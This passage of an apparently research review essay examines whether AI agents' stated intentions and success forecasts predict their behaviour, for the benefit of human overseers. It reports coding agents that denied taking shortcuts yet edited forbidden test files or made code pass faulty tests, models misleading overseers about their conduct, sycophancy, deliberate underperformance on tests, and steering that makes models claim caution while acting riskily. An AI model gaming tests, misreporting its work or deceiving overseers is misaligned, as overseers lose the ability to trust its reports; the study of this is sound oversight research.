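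The earlier experiments suggest that each of these steps is difficult for models. Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, the models' forecasts about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. Llama lost its advantage over GPT-4o when it had to imagine a user's objection as well as its own reply.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that models have some self-knowledge and sometimes acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. But they point out that a short description fits many different situations, a problem that better self-knowledge wouldn't remove. For example, a paragraph about a stuck coding agent might fit a thousand real jobs, and the agent would edit the tests in three of them. To tell the overseer more than "no", the model would have to simulate a representative sample of the jobs and state a probability, and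 its sample might miss the rare cases.

A model that could predict its own actions might still not report them accurately. It could deceive the overseer, or give the answer the overseer seems to want. If it answers yes to one wording of a scenario and no to another with the same meaning, at least one of the answers is wrong. And if a chat model is in effect playing a character, the character's answers may not match what the model would do when given a computer to use.

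Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests when acting as agents. People show a similar gap between what they say they would do and what they do. In one experiment, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did when they faced a real one. In another, the gap was wider when the description gave less context. These findings are good reason to doubt that a model's stated intentions match its later actions, but they don't measure how well a specific intention predicts a specific act.

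### Within one conversation and across two

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eleven models' stated intentions matched their later behaviour, and compared two kinds of questionnaire. The Big Five questionnaire covers broad personality traits such as conscientiousness, with items like "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other kind is based on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes, social expectations and a sense of control lead to an intention, which then leads to an act. Its items name the act and its setting, as Ajzen and Fishbein had recommended. For example, before a card game, a model rated how strongly it intended to flip cards carefully.

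The card game measures risk-taking, because each extra card may bring a loss. The other tasks tested sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias in sorting words. The researchers ran each model in 54 slightly different set-ups, varying the standing instructions and the randomness of its word choice, and correlated what it said with what it did. In the card game, a positive correlation means the model played more carefully in the set-ups where it had stated more careful intentions. It doesn't show that the model was right about how carefully it plays overall.

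| Behaviour | Statement and act in one conversation | Statement and act in separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding the bias test. On the same three tasks, no Big Five trait had a correlation above 0.07. The models varied widely. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53, which means it tended to do the opposite of what it had just said.

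In separate conversations, only two of the eleven models still showed a clearly positive correlation, and Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The last column of the table, which compares a model's behaviour after the questionnaire with its behaviour in a fresh conversation, explains much of the drop. For sycophancy that correlation was about zero, even though the models described themselves similarly both times (0.59), and three models came close to reversing their behaviour. Their sycophancy must have depended heavily on whether the questionnaire was still in the conversation.

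Implicit bias showed the most stable link between stated intention and behavior across conversations, but the link was negative. In set-ups where a model declared a stronger intention to sort words without bias, it gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as what theory predicts, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. An overseer who trusted the model's stated intention would therefore expect less bias in the set-ups that produced more.

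The researchers also gave the models characters, using 30 short descriptions of people. This mostly made the models' self-descriptions more stable from one conversation to the next, but it didn't make any model's behaviour match its self-description. A company that gives its assistant a cautious personality may therefore find that it talks cautiously but doesn't act that way.

### Moving the words and the behaviour separately

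A questionnaire and a task may put a model in such different states that we shouldn't expect its answers to match its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tried to rule this out with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. They made the same change inside four small open models while the models answered two questionnaires and while they played the card game and a game in which each pump of a balloon increases the reward but risks losing it.

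The patterns built from descriptions of a risk-taker ("seeks thrills and adventure") or from broad personality profiles clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but they didn't clearly change the play in any of 40. Patterns built from the model's own choices in a game changed the play in all 16 combinations but hardly affected the questionnaire answers. Only patterns built from instructions for the game, such as to flip as many cards as possible, changed both. Only 32% of their effect on play remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, mainly a push towards larger quantities.

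Combining two patterns could also make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

This is limited evidence about ordinary self-reports, because changing a model's answers directly doesn't show that they are normally unconnected to its behavior. The stronger evidence is that the questionnaire answers stayed the same when the play changed, since a model that knew itself should have reported the change. But the patterns that changed play in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other, so they hadn't made the model a risk-taker in general. Neither questionnaire asks about the games, so the old answers may still have been true. A fairer test would ask the steered model about the card game itself.

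The study also covers only single decisions by models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, not long tasks by leading agents. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a retrained model has become more careful because it describes itself that way.

### Preferences, advice and effort

A preference is less definite than an intention, but an overseer would want to know if an agent worked less hard for causes it disliked. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They asked five leading models, which they don't name, to choose between every pair of 72 entities that someone might donate to. Then, in separate conversations, they measured how the models behaved towards the same entities.

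When a user asked which of two entities to give money to, the models' advice matched their preferences almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the size of the differences.) A close match is unsurprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. Refusals are a better test. Models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got an answer. The models needed more attempts for entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

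Preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. In a reading test, Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers would win money for one of the entities. Two models did better for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One did worse for entities it preferred, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer agentic tasks, the researchers found no effect of preferences in any model.

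*Do LLMs have desires* describes a similar result for writing. Its researchers told seven models that a good essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation would bring about an outcome the model had earlier ranked high or low. No model wrote reliably better for outcomes it preferred, and even the prospect of saving a thousand lives made no difference. Telling the models to try harder did improve the writing. One commenter objected that the models could probably tell the stakes were fictional. The reply was that harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did make the writing worse.

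The question remains open because *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence and success are different measures, so both findings could be right. For now, an agent's preferences seem to predict its recommendations well but its task performance poorly.

### Letting a model answer "it depends"

How closely a model's words match its choices also depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then worked out a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely across models.

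The match improved when models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A model that can't abstain has to choose between creativity and adaptability even if it has no preference, and such arbitrary choices make the ranking less meaningful. But when models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

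An overseer should therefore let an agent answer "it depends", because a forced yes or no may not express any intention. There is less reason to allow that answer in tests of behaviour, since an agent at work has to either edit the test file or leave it alone. The forced dilemmas are more realistic in that respect, but they are still short texts with fixed options, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would count them as a questionnaire.

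When models could give neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons, the more capable ones tended to match their own rankings better (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that more capable models are more coherent across settings, so an observer needs less information about a particular setting to predict what they will do. But even a model's choices in one exercise may not carry over to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off choices than in strategic games, so anyone relying on the one-off choices would have expected better conduct than the models showed in the games.

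### Shortcuts refused and shortcuts taken

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) comes closest to the overseer's situation because it compares what models said about shortcuts with what the same models did as coding agents. The researchers gave each of seven models 200 dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped so that the results looked clean. The models answered half of the dilemmas as themselves and half after being told to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation. They chose the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas when answering as themselves and 64 times in 700 when told to assume human impulses.

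Five of the models then worked on 20 small programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Each task had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker required the program to ignore capitals and punctuation, but to pass one of the tests it had to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent's instructions were to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they also stated that a program had to pass all the tests to be accepted. Ozer and Nti counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or made its program pass the faulty test.

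Each model did every task six times, at three levels of pressure, each with and without a note that a human would review its changes, for a total of 120 runs per model. The researchers later repeated these runs with the other two models.

| Model | Chose the shortcut in the dilemmas | Cheated in the coding tasks | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 240 | – |
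| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 of 400 | 161 of 240 | 53 of 161 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |

The two Claude models refused every shortcut in the dilemmas and took none in the coding tasks. They reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 runs. GPT-5.6 also refused every shortcut in the dilemmas, mostly on moral grounds, but then cheated in 86% of its coding runs.

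Across the five original models, each tested at three levels of pressure, the rank correlation between stated willingness to cheat and actual cheating was 0.30 (p = .27). With only 15 data points, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7, so the contrast between GPT-5.6's answers and its conduct is better evidence than the correlation. In this small sample, admitting a willingness to take shortcuts was a more reliable signal than denying it. Both models that often chose shortcuts in the dilemmas later cheated, but so did three of the five that never or rarely chose them.

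The three original models that cheated gave the user a clear explanation of the conflict in 72 of 264 cheating runs (27%). Their answers to the dilemmas did not predict which models would do so. Kimi and GPT-5.6 both refused every shortcut in the dilemmas, but Kimi explained the conflict in 84% of its cheating runs and GPT-5.6 in 18%.

The dilemmas were also a poor guide to the conditions that would make cheating more likely. With human impulses, DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under a threat of shutdown. In the coding tasks, a shutdown threat made no difference to the three original models that cheated, whereas repeated failure and criticism raised their cheating from 68% to 86%. DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes explained their refusals by the risk of getting caught, but the note about a human reviewer hardly affected how often they cheated. GPT-5.6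 never gave that as its main reason, and the note cut its cheating from 97% to 75%. (These breakdowns weren't part of the researchers' registered plan, so they are more likely to be flukes than the main results.)

It is debatable how much of this counts as misbehaviour. The shortcuts in the dilemmas were fairly obviously dubious, but the coding instructions set two conflicting goals without saying which came first. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models cheated in a total of 280 runs. GPT-5.6 never edited the test file, so it may have resolved the conflict in favour of the tests. However, in about a third of its cheating runs, it called the approach a hack or cheating in its reasoning. Qwen and DeepSeek more clearly misbehaved, because they edited the test file in 27 runs between them even though this was forbidden.

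The dilemmas also never included the precise question, "If a test contradicts the specification, which will you follow?" The study therefore shows that a general refusal to take shortcuts is poor evidence of what an agent will do in a conflict nobody foresaw, though a precise forecast might have been better evidence.

### Self-knowledge or consistency with earlier text?

Models predict their behaviour more accurately when asked about a specific act than about their personality, unless the question describes the misconduct so bluntly that the model flatly denies it. Agreement between what a model says and does also lasts better when the behaviour doesn't depend on what else is in the prompt, as with honesty about confidence. Asking the question and testing the behaviour in the same conversation made a large difference for sycophancy, but this may have little to do with self-knowledge. A language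 model's output depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own answers, so a model that has just written that it will play carefully may do so because that sentence is in the conversation.

But models don't always follow what is already in the conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted against intentions it had stated earlier in the same conversation. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values in its instructions, its choices in the dilemmas didn't reliably move closer to that ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

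Ozer and Nti also asked models to choose between money now and more money later, and told them they were under pressure. They measured impatience with a discount rate, which is higher when a model gives up more money to be paid sooner. The rate rose 2.8-fold when the sentence about pressure opened a new conversation, and 12.6-fold when it followed a first round of answers. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Earlier text can therefore move a model away from its previous answers as well as towards them.

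Honesty about confidence is the best candidate for self-knowledge, because most of the correlation remained when the statement and the act were in separate conversations. Even so, training may have shaped both the stated attitude and the behaviour without teaching the model anything about itself. A direct test would replace the model's stated intention with its opposite before the task begins, much as Johansson and colleagues swapped the photographs. If the behaviour followed the altered statement, the original agreement probably came from the model staying consistent with earlier text.

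An overseer who wants to learn about an agent's tendencies from its stated intentions should ask about them in one conversation and assign the work in another. The agent's actions will usually match its stated intentions less closely, but any match that remains can't be the result of the agent reading what it said it would do.

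## Can agents forecast whether they will succeed at a task?

The agent with the login bug also gave itself an 80% chance of success. Success forecasts are mostly about ability rather than inclination, and they are easy to score in bulk because every finished job either succeeds or fails.

### From knowing an answer to finishing a job

Researchers first studied forecasts of success on single questions. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", a model's estimate of its chance of answering a question correctly. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), they showed that models can learn to make this estimate for factual questions.

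A model can learn to forecast its own success in a shallow way. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to forecast their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The forecasts tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is consistent but wrong, so a forecast based on consistency would be confidently mistaken and would not give an overseer the warning it needs.

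Kaddour and colleagues extend the idea from questions to jobs with P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I),

where I is the information available to the forecaster, such as the task description, the code or a finished repair. Recalling a capital city takes one step, but repairing software may take dozens of edits, commands and test runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, point out that choosing the wrong tool early on can ruin the rest of a run and still leave the agent highly confident in the result. Tools can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with what the model knows.

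An agent may also be unsure because the request is unclear. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of an agent told to find a shirt. The agent may be unsure because the shop sells many similar shirts, or because the user didn't mention a colour or size. In the second case it should ask the user, but a single percentage doesn't distinguish the two. Matsnev had agents report both their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seemed, and tested them on tasks of which half lacked necessary details. In a simulated household, agents that reported both numbers were better at judging when to ask. Their average F1 score, which combines how many of their questions were warranted with how many incomplete requests they caught, was 73% higher than that of agents that reported one number and couldn't see their earlier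 reports, and 36% higher than that of agents that reported one number and could. An overseer who sees a low confidence figure should therefore find out whether the task is hard or the instructions are vague.

### Contracts worth a dollar

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt each task separately. They switched off step-by-step reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the task in private and base its "forecast" on the solution.

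Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. Most models still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this. The Claude models improved as they became more capable, but most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

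The next experiment tested whether experience of failure helps. The model played a contractor who was offered nine Python tasks in a row. For each task, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one lost a dollar. Earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every task would earn nothing on average, as would declining every task. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of $4.50 over the nine offers.

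The instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence, but after eight offers every model still forecast success more than half the time. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat but accepted far fewer contracts, reaching the ideal rate of about 50% by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, meaning it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

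A model can decide rationally and still lose money if its forecasts are too high. With a probability p of success, the expected profit from accepting a contract is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so accepting pays when p is above 50%. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of success but forecasts 80%. Its forecast implies an average profit of 60 cents from accepting, but the actual average is a loss of 20 cents. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' bad decisions were mostly rational choices based on forecasts that were too high. Nearly all of each model's decisions fitted a simple rule of accepting when its forecast was above some threshold.

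The thresholds also show how the models weighed losses against gains. At its threshold, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is its profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on having that much. Take a model with no profit yet that accepts only above 75%. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, the equation gives u(−1) = −3, so the model treats losing a dollar as three times as bad as gaining a dollar is good. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. That partly made up for their overconfidence, and it helps explain how a small drop in Sonnet's forecasts could go with a large drop in the contracts it accepted.

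Barkan and colleagues take the close fit between forecasts and decisions as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But each model gave its forecast and then its decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "85%" may accept to stay consistent with that number, just as a questionnaire can influence behaviour later in the same conversation. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game that avoids this problem, in which the model never states a number but chooses whether to answer a question or hand it over. If it has a usable sense of its own confidence, it should hand over the questions it tends to get wrong. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that models playing such a game tended to behave overconfidently on reasoning questions, so the overconfidence isn't confined to stated percentages.

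The contract experiment also can't show that a model's forecasts reflect anything specific to that model. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Forecasts based on what is hard for language models in general would have been enough to make a profit, and the generic-agent question might have worked just as well.

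Overconfidence could help overseers detect a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. To score exactly 50 out of 100, the model would have to predict accurately which questions it could answer. If it predicted that it could answer all 100, deliberately failed 50, and got only 60% of the others right, it would score 30. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice. They also warn that calibration could improve quickly, which would remove this protection.

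### Before, during and after the work

To test forecasts on longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems and allowed up to 70 tool calls on each. A tool call is one command or piece of code that the agent runs. After every call, the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first call, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with the problem.

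The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first their forecasts became more informative, because their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve. But it rose slowly on problems they went on to fail too, and late in the task their forecasts distinguished the two groups less well than at the start. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident.

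The jobs that Kaddour and colleagues used were harder. They took 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that require changing 107 lines across four files on average. The forecaster was a second agent built on the same model as the one that did the work. These are their results from February 2026:

| Model | Jobs that succeeded | Average forecast before the work | Average forecast after the work | Average forecast after looking for bugs |
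|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The thesis students also expected to do better than they did, but those who expected to take longer generally did take longer. The agents' forecasts did little to distinguish the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. The next table gives the forecasts' AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

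| Model | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

Only one of these intervals lies wholly above 0.5, the score for random ranking.

The models' forecasts before starting work had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of each model's overall success rate. Forecasting GPT-5.2-Codex's overall rate of 35% for every job would score 0.23 (lower is better), while the model's own forecasts scored 0.33. For Claude the figures are 0.20 and 0.34, and for Gemini 0.17 and 0.77. Looking for bugs improved all three models' scores, but not enough to beat the constant forecast. An overseer who knew an agent's past success rate on similar jobs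 would therefore have done better to use that rate every time than to rely on the agent's own forecasts.

The forecasts also erred more towards overconfidence than underconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed jobs put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while 11% of the forecasts for successful jobs put it below 30%. For agents like these, failure after a confident forecast is normal and isn't suspicious by itself.

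Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its true success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. These drops would be little help to an overseer trying to stop failing runs early, because confidence was about as low on the jobs that succeeded as on those that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successful jobs (46 percentage points) than on failed ones (38).

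Barkan and colleagues saw the Sonnet models' confidence rise during the work, so the two studies differ on the direction of the change. They also used different models, tasks and ways of asking. Barkan and colleagues had the working agent report its own chances of success, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished run to another agent and told it to consider signs of confusion. That prompt may well make a forecaster more doubtful regardless of how the work is going.

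In all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the jobs slightly better than those made after it, even though the later forecaster could see the finished repair. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair anchors the forecaster. One job was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent had to consider what could go wrong, and it gave a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on the exact name of an internal setting, which it couldn't look up. Afterward, the reviewing agent saw code that seemed sound, although it contained a guess, and gave an 82% chance. The repair failed. A reviewer built on the same model would also have trouble noticing a wrong guess, since it probably lacks the same knowledge.

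The evidence for this pattern is thin, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. If early and late forecasts were equally good, all three differences would favour the early one by chance about one time in eight, or more often if the models' results were correlated because they worked on the same 100 tasks. The four models in the other study whose forecasts improved by the end are also evidence against a general rule. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that a forecast made with more information is better.

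In the last version of the experiment, the reviewing agent had to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a repair would work. One repair added a missing field to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary reviewer found the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%. The repair failed. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per job.

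Looking for bugs can improve forecasts in two ways. It may lower them all, which improves calibration when most jobs fail but doesn't show which ones will. Or it may lower them more for bad repairs, which gives the overseer new information. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successful jobs and 12 on failed ones, so the search added nothing that rescaling couldn't. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts to fit the observed outcomes did much better, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30, though when forecasts barely separate successes from failures, rescaling mostly turns them all into the overall success rate. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Those two models may have found real faults, but with so few jobs the difference could be chance.

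Asking several models for a second opinion didn't solve the problem. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction about success for 87% of tasks, but they were right about only 13% of those, presumably because they shared the same optimism. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right about 38% of those. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's repairs as well as their own, so favouritism doesn't explain the optimism. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own.

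### Reading the run instead of asking the agent

Zhang and colleagues leave the agent's opinion out and predict success from the record of its run. When a language model gives a low probability to a word that it writes, this suggests hesitation. From these word probabilities, the researchers calculate 48 features of the run. Some describe how the model's confidence changes from one step to the next or fluctuates within a step. Others describe the first and last steps, or the length of the run. The predicted chance of success is then

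C = σ(w · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where x is the list of features and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b come from earlier runs whose outcomes are known. A reduced version of the method keeps only the most useful features.

The table compares this reduced version with the agents' stated confidence on three sets of questions, as of January 2026. Lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better.

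| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, run features | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, run features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard, many fields) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the method made calibration almost perfect but hardly improved the ranking of runs, probably because it had learned mainly that agents nearly always fail this exam. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method learned from runs with known outcomes while nobody corrected the agents' stated confidence. A much simpler correction to the word probabilities in the last step of a run cut the calibration error on GPQA from 0.42 to 0.14, close to the method's 0.10. The better ranking on SimpleQA and GPQA is more impressive, since rescaling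 alone can't produce it.

Signs of failure carry over to new kinds of tasks better than the success rate does. When Zhang and colleagues trained the method on MMLU-Pro, another exam, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked the runs as well as a version trained on Humanity's Last Exam, but its calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. Training on seven sets of questions worked better. On GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, the version trained this way had a calibration error of 0.12, against 0.14 for one trained on GAIA itself, though it ranked the runs slightly less well (0.65 against 0.69).

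These results suggest that a run contains information about its outcome that the agent's stated percentage leaves out. But the method needs the complete run, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to start a job. It also needs the word probabilities, which Matsnev notes most commercial services don't provide. Zhang and colleagues tested the method mostly on questions with short answers, not on long software jobs.

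### Abilities that models deny having

Models can also underestimate themselves. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this in October 2026 with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Finance researchers often test a model by having it "predict" past prices, but this doesn't show that the model can forecast if it remembers them. Qian and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would reliably report remembering them.

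GPT-5 picked the correct value for 76% of the facts, excluding those anyone could guess from the previous month's figure, compared with about 27% by chance. A separate question listed each possible answer twice, once with a claim to know the value and once with a statement that the model was guessing. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the full set, but it had picked the correct value for 61% of the facts it didn't claim to know. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a guess.

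Some of GPT-5's denials may depend on what counts as knowing. A person who could pick $55.51 out of four prices might honestly say they didn't know the price, and GPT-5's denials were most excessive for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed knowledge only 5% of the time. Its claims were still informative, because it answered correctly on 95% of the facts it said it knew. The small model Qwen3-8B overclaimed, saying it knew 71% of the facts but getting only 36% right. An instruction can also change what a model says about its abilities without changing them. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

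*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports quick experiments in which recent models underestimated their general capabilities. Variengien asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Fable is one of the two models at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Letting the models search the web and test their own abilities with code barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out how recent their training data was and concluding that they must be newer than they had thought.

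Variengien suspects that models' beliefs about themselves come mainly from what their training text says about older models, not from their own performance. This would fit the finding that models asked about their misbehaviour show little knowledge specific to themselves. Models could still be overconfident about particular tasks. A model asked how capable it is may base its answer on the weaker models described in its training text, but when given a particular bug, it can identify a plausible fix and few of the ways that fix could go wrong.

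The direction of the error may also change just because models improve. The newest models in the two coding studies were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Much stronger models were available by late 2026, though Hong reports that none of the six she and her colleagues tried on real tasks from their own work met the standard they expect of an employee. An agent that always forecasts a 75% chance of success is badly overconfident if it completes 30% of its jobs, well calibrated if it completes 75%, and underconfident if it completes 95%, but its forecasts never help an overseer choose between two jobs. Even if a late-2026 agent's average forecast matched its success rate, an overseer would therefore still need evidence that it gives lower forecasts to the jobs it fails.

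## Does making a forecast, or training on forecasts, change the behaviour being forecast?

Forecasting one's own behaviour might change that behaviour, and in people it does, at least slightly.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Steven Sherman published in 1980. Callers asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. Nearly half said yes. A few days later another caller made the request, and 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't made a forecast. Forecasting could also reduce compliance. Students underestimated how readily they would write an essay against their own opinion, and those who made a forecast first refused more often. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because making the forecast moved the behaviour towards it.

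Later results were less dramatic. In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that asking students whether they expected to vote raised their turnout by about 25 percentage points, but a 2003 replication with more than a thousand voters found no effect. Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests in 2016 and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects for behaviours that were easy or socially desirable. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of studies on health behaviours found an average effect of only 0.09 standard deviations, and signs that journals had favoured positive results.

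An effect of 0.24 would raise the rate of daffodil buying in Epley and Dunning's study from 43% to about 54%, still far below the 83% the students had forecast.

### Asking a model first

A direct test would give an AI agent the same job many times and ask for a forecast at the start of half the runs. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Blandfort and Pawar explicitly assume that asking a model about its behaviour doesn't change the behaviour. That assumption is safe when the question and the task are in separate conversations, but less safe when an agent starts work with its own forecast still in its context.

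The closest evidence comes from the questionnaire study by Kocielnik and colleagues. Several models almost never gave in to someone who disagreed with them when the questionnaire was in the same conversation, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time when it was in a separate one. However, the questionnaire described a policy, such as relying on independent judgement, as well as asking for a forecast, and models tended to adopt the policy they had been asked about. A neutral question might have had much less effect.

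In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested whether a statement of confidence changes what a model does next. They interrupted models at the end of their reasoning about a question, inserted "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let them continue. The models could then answer or call a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the models called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

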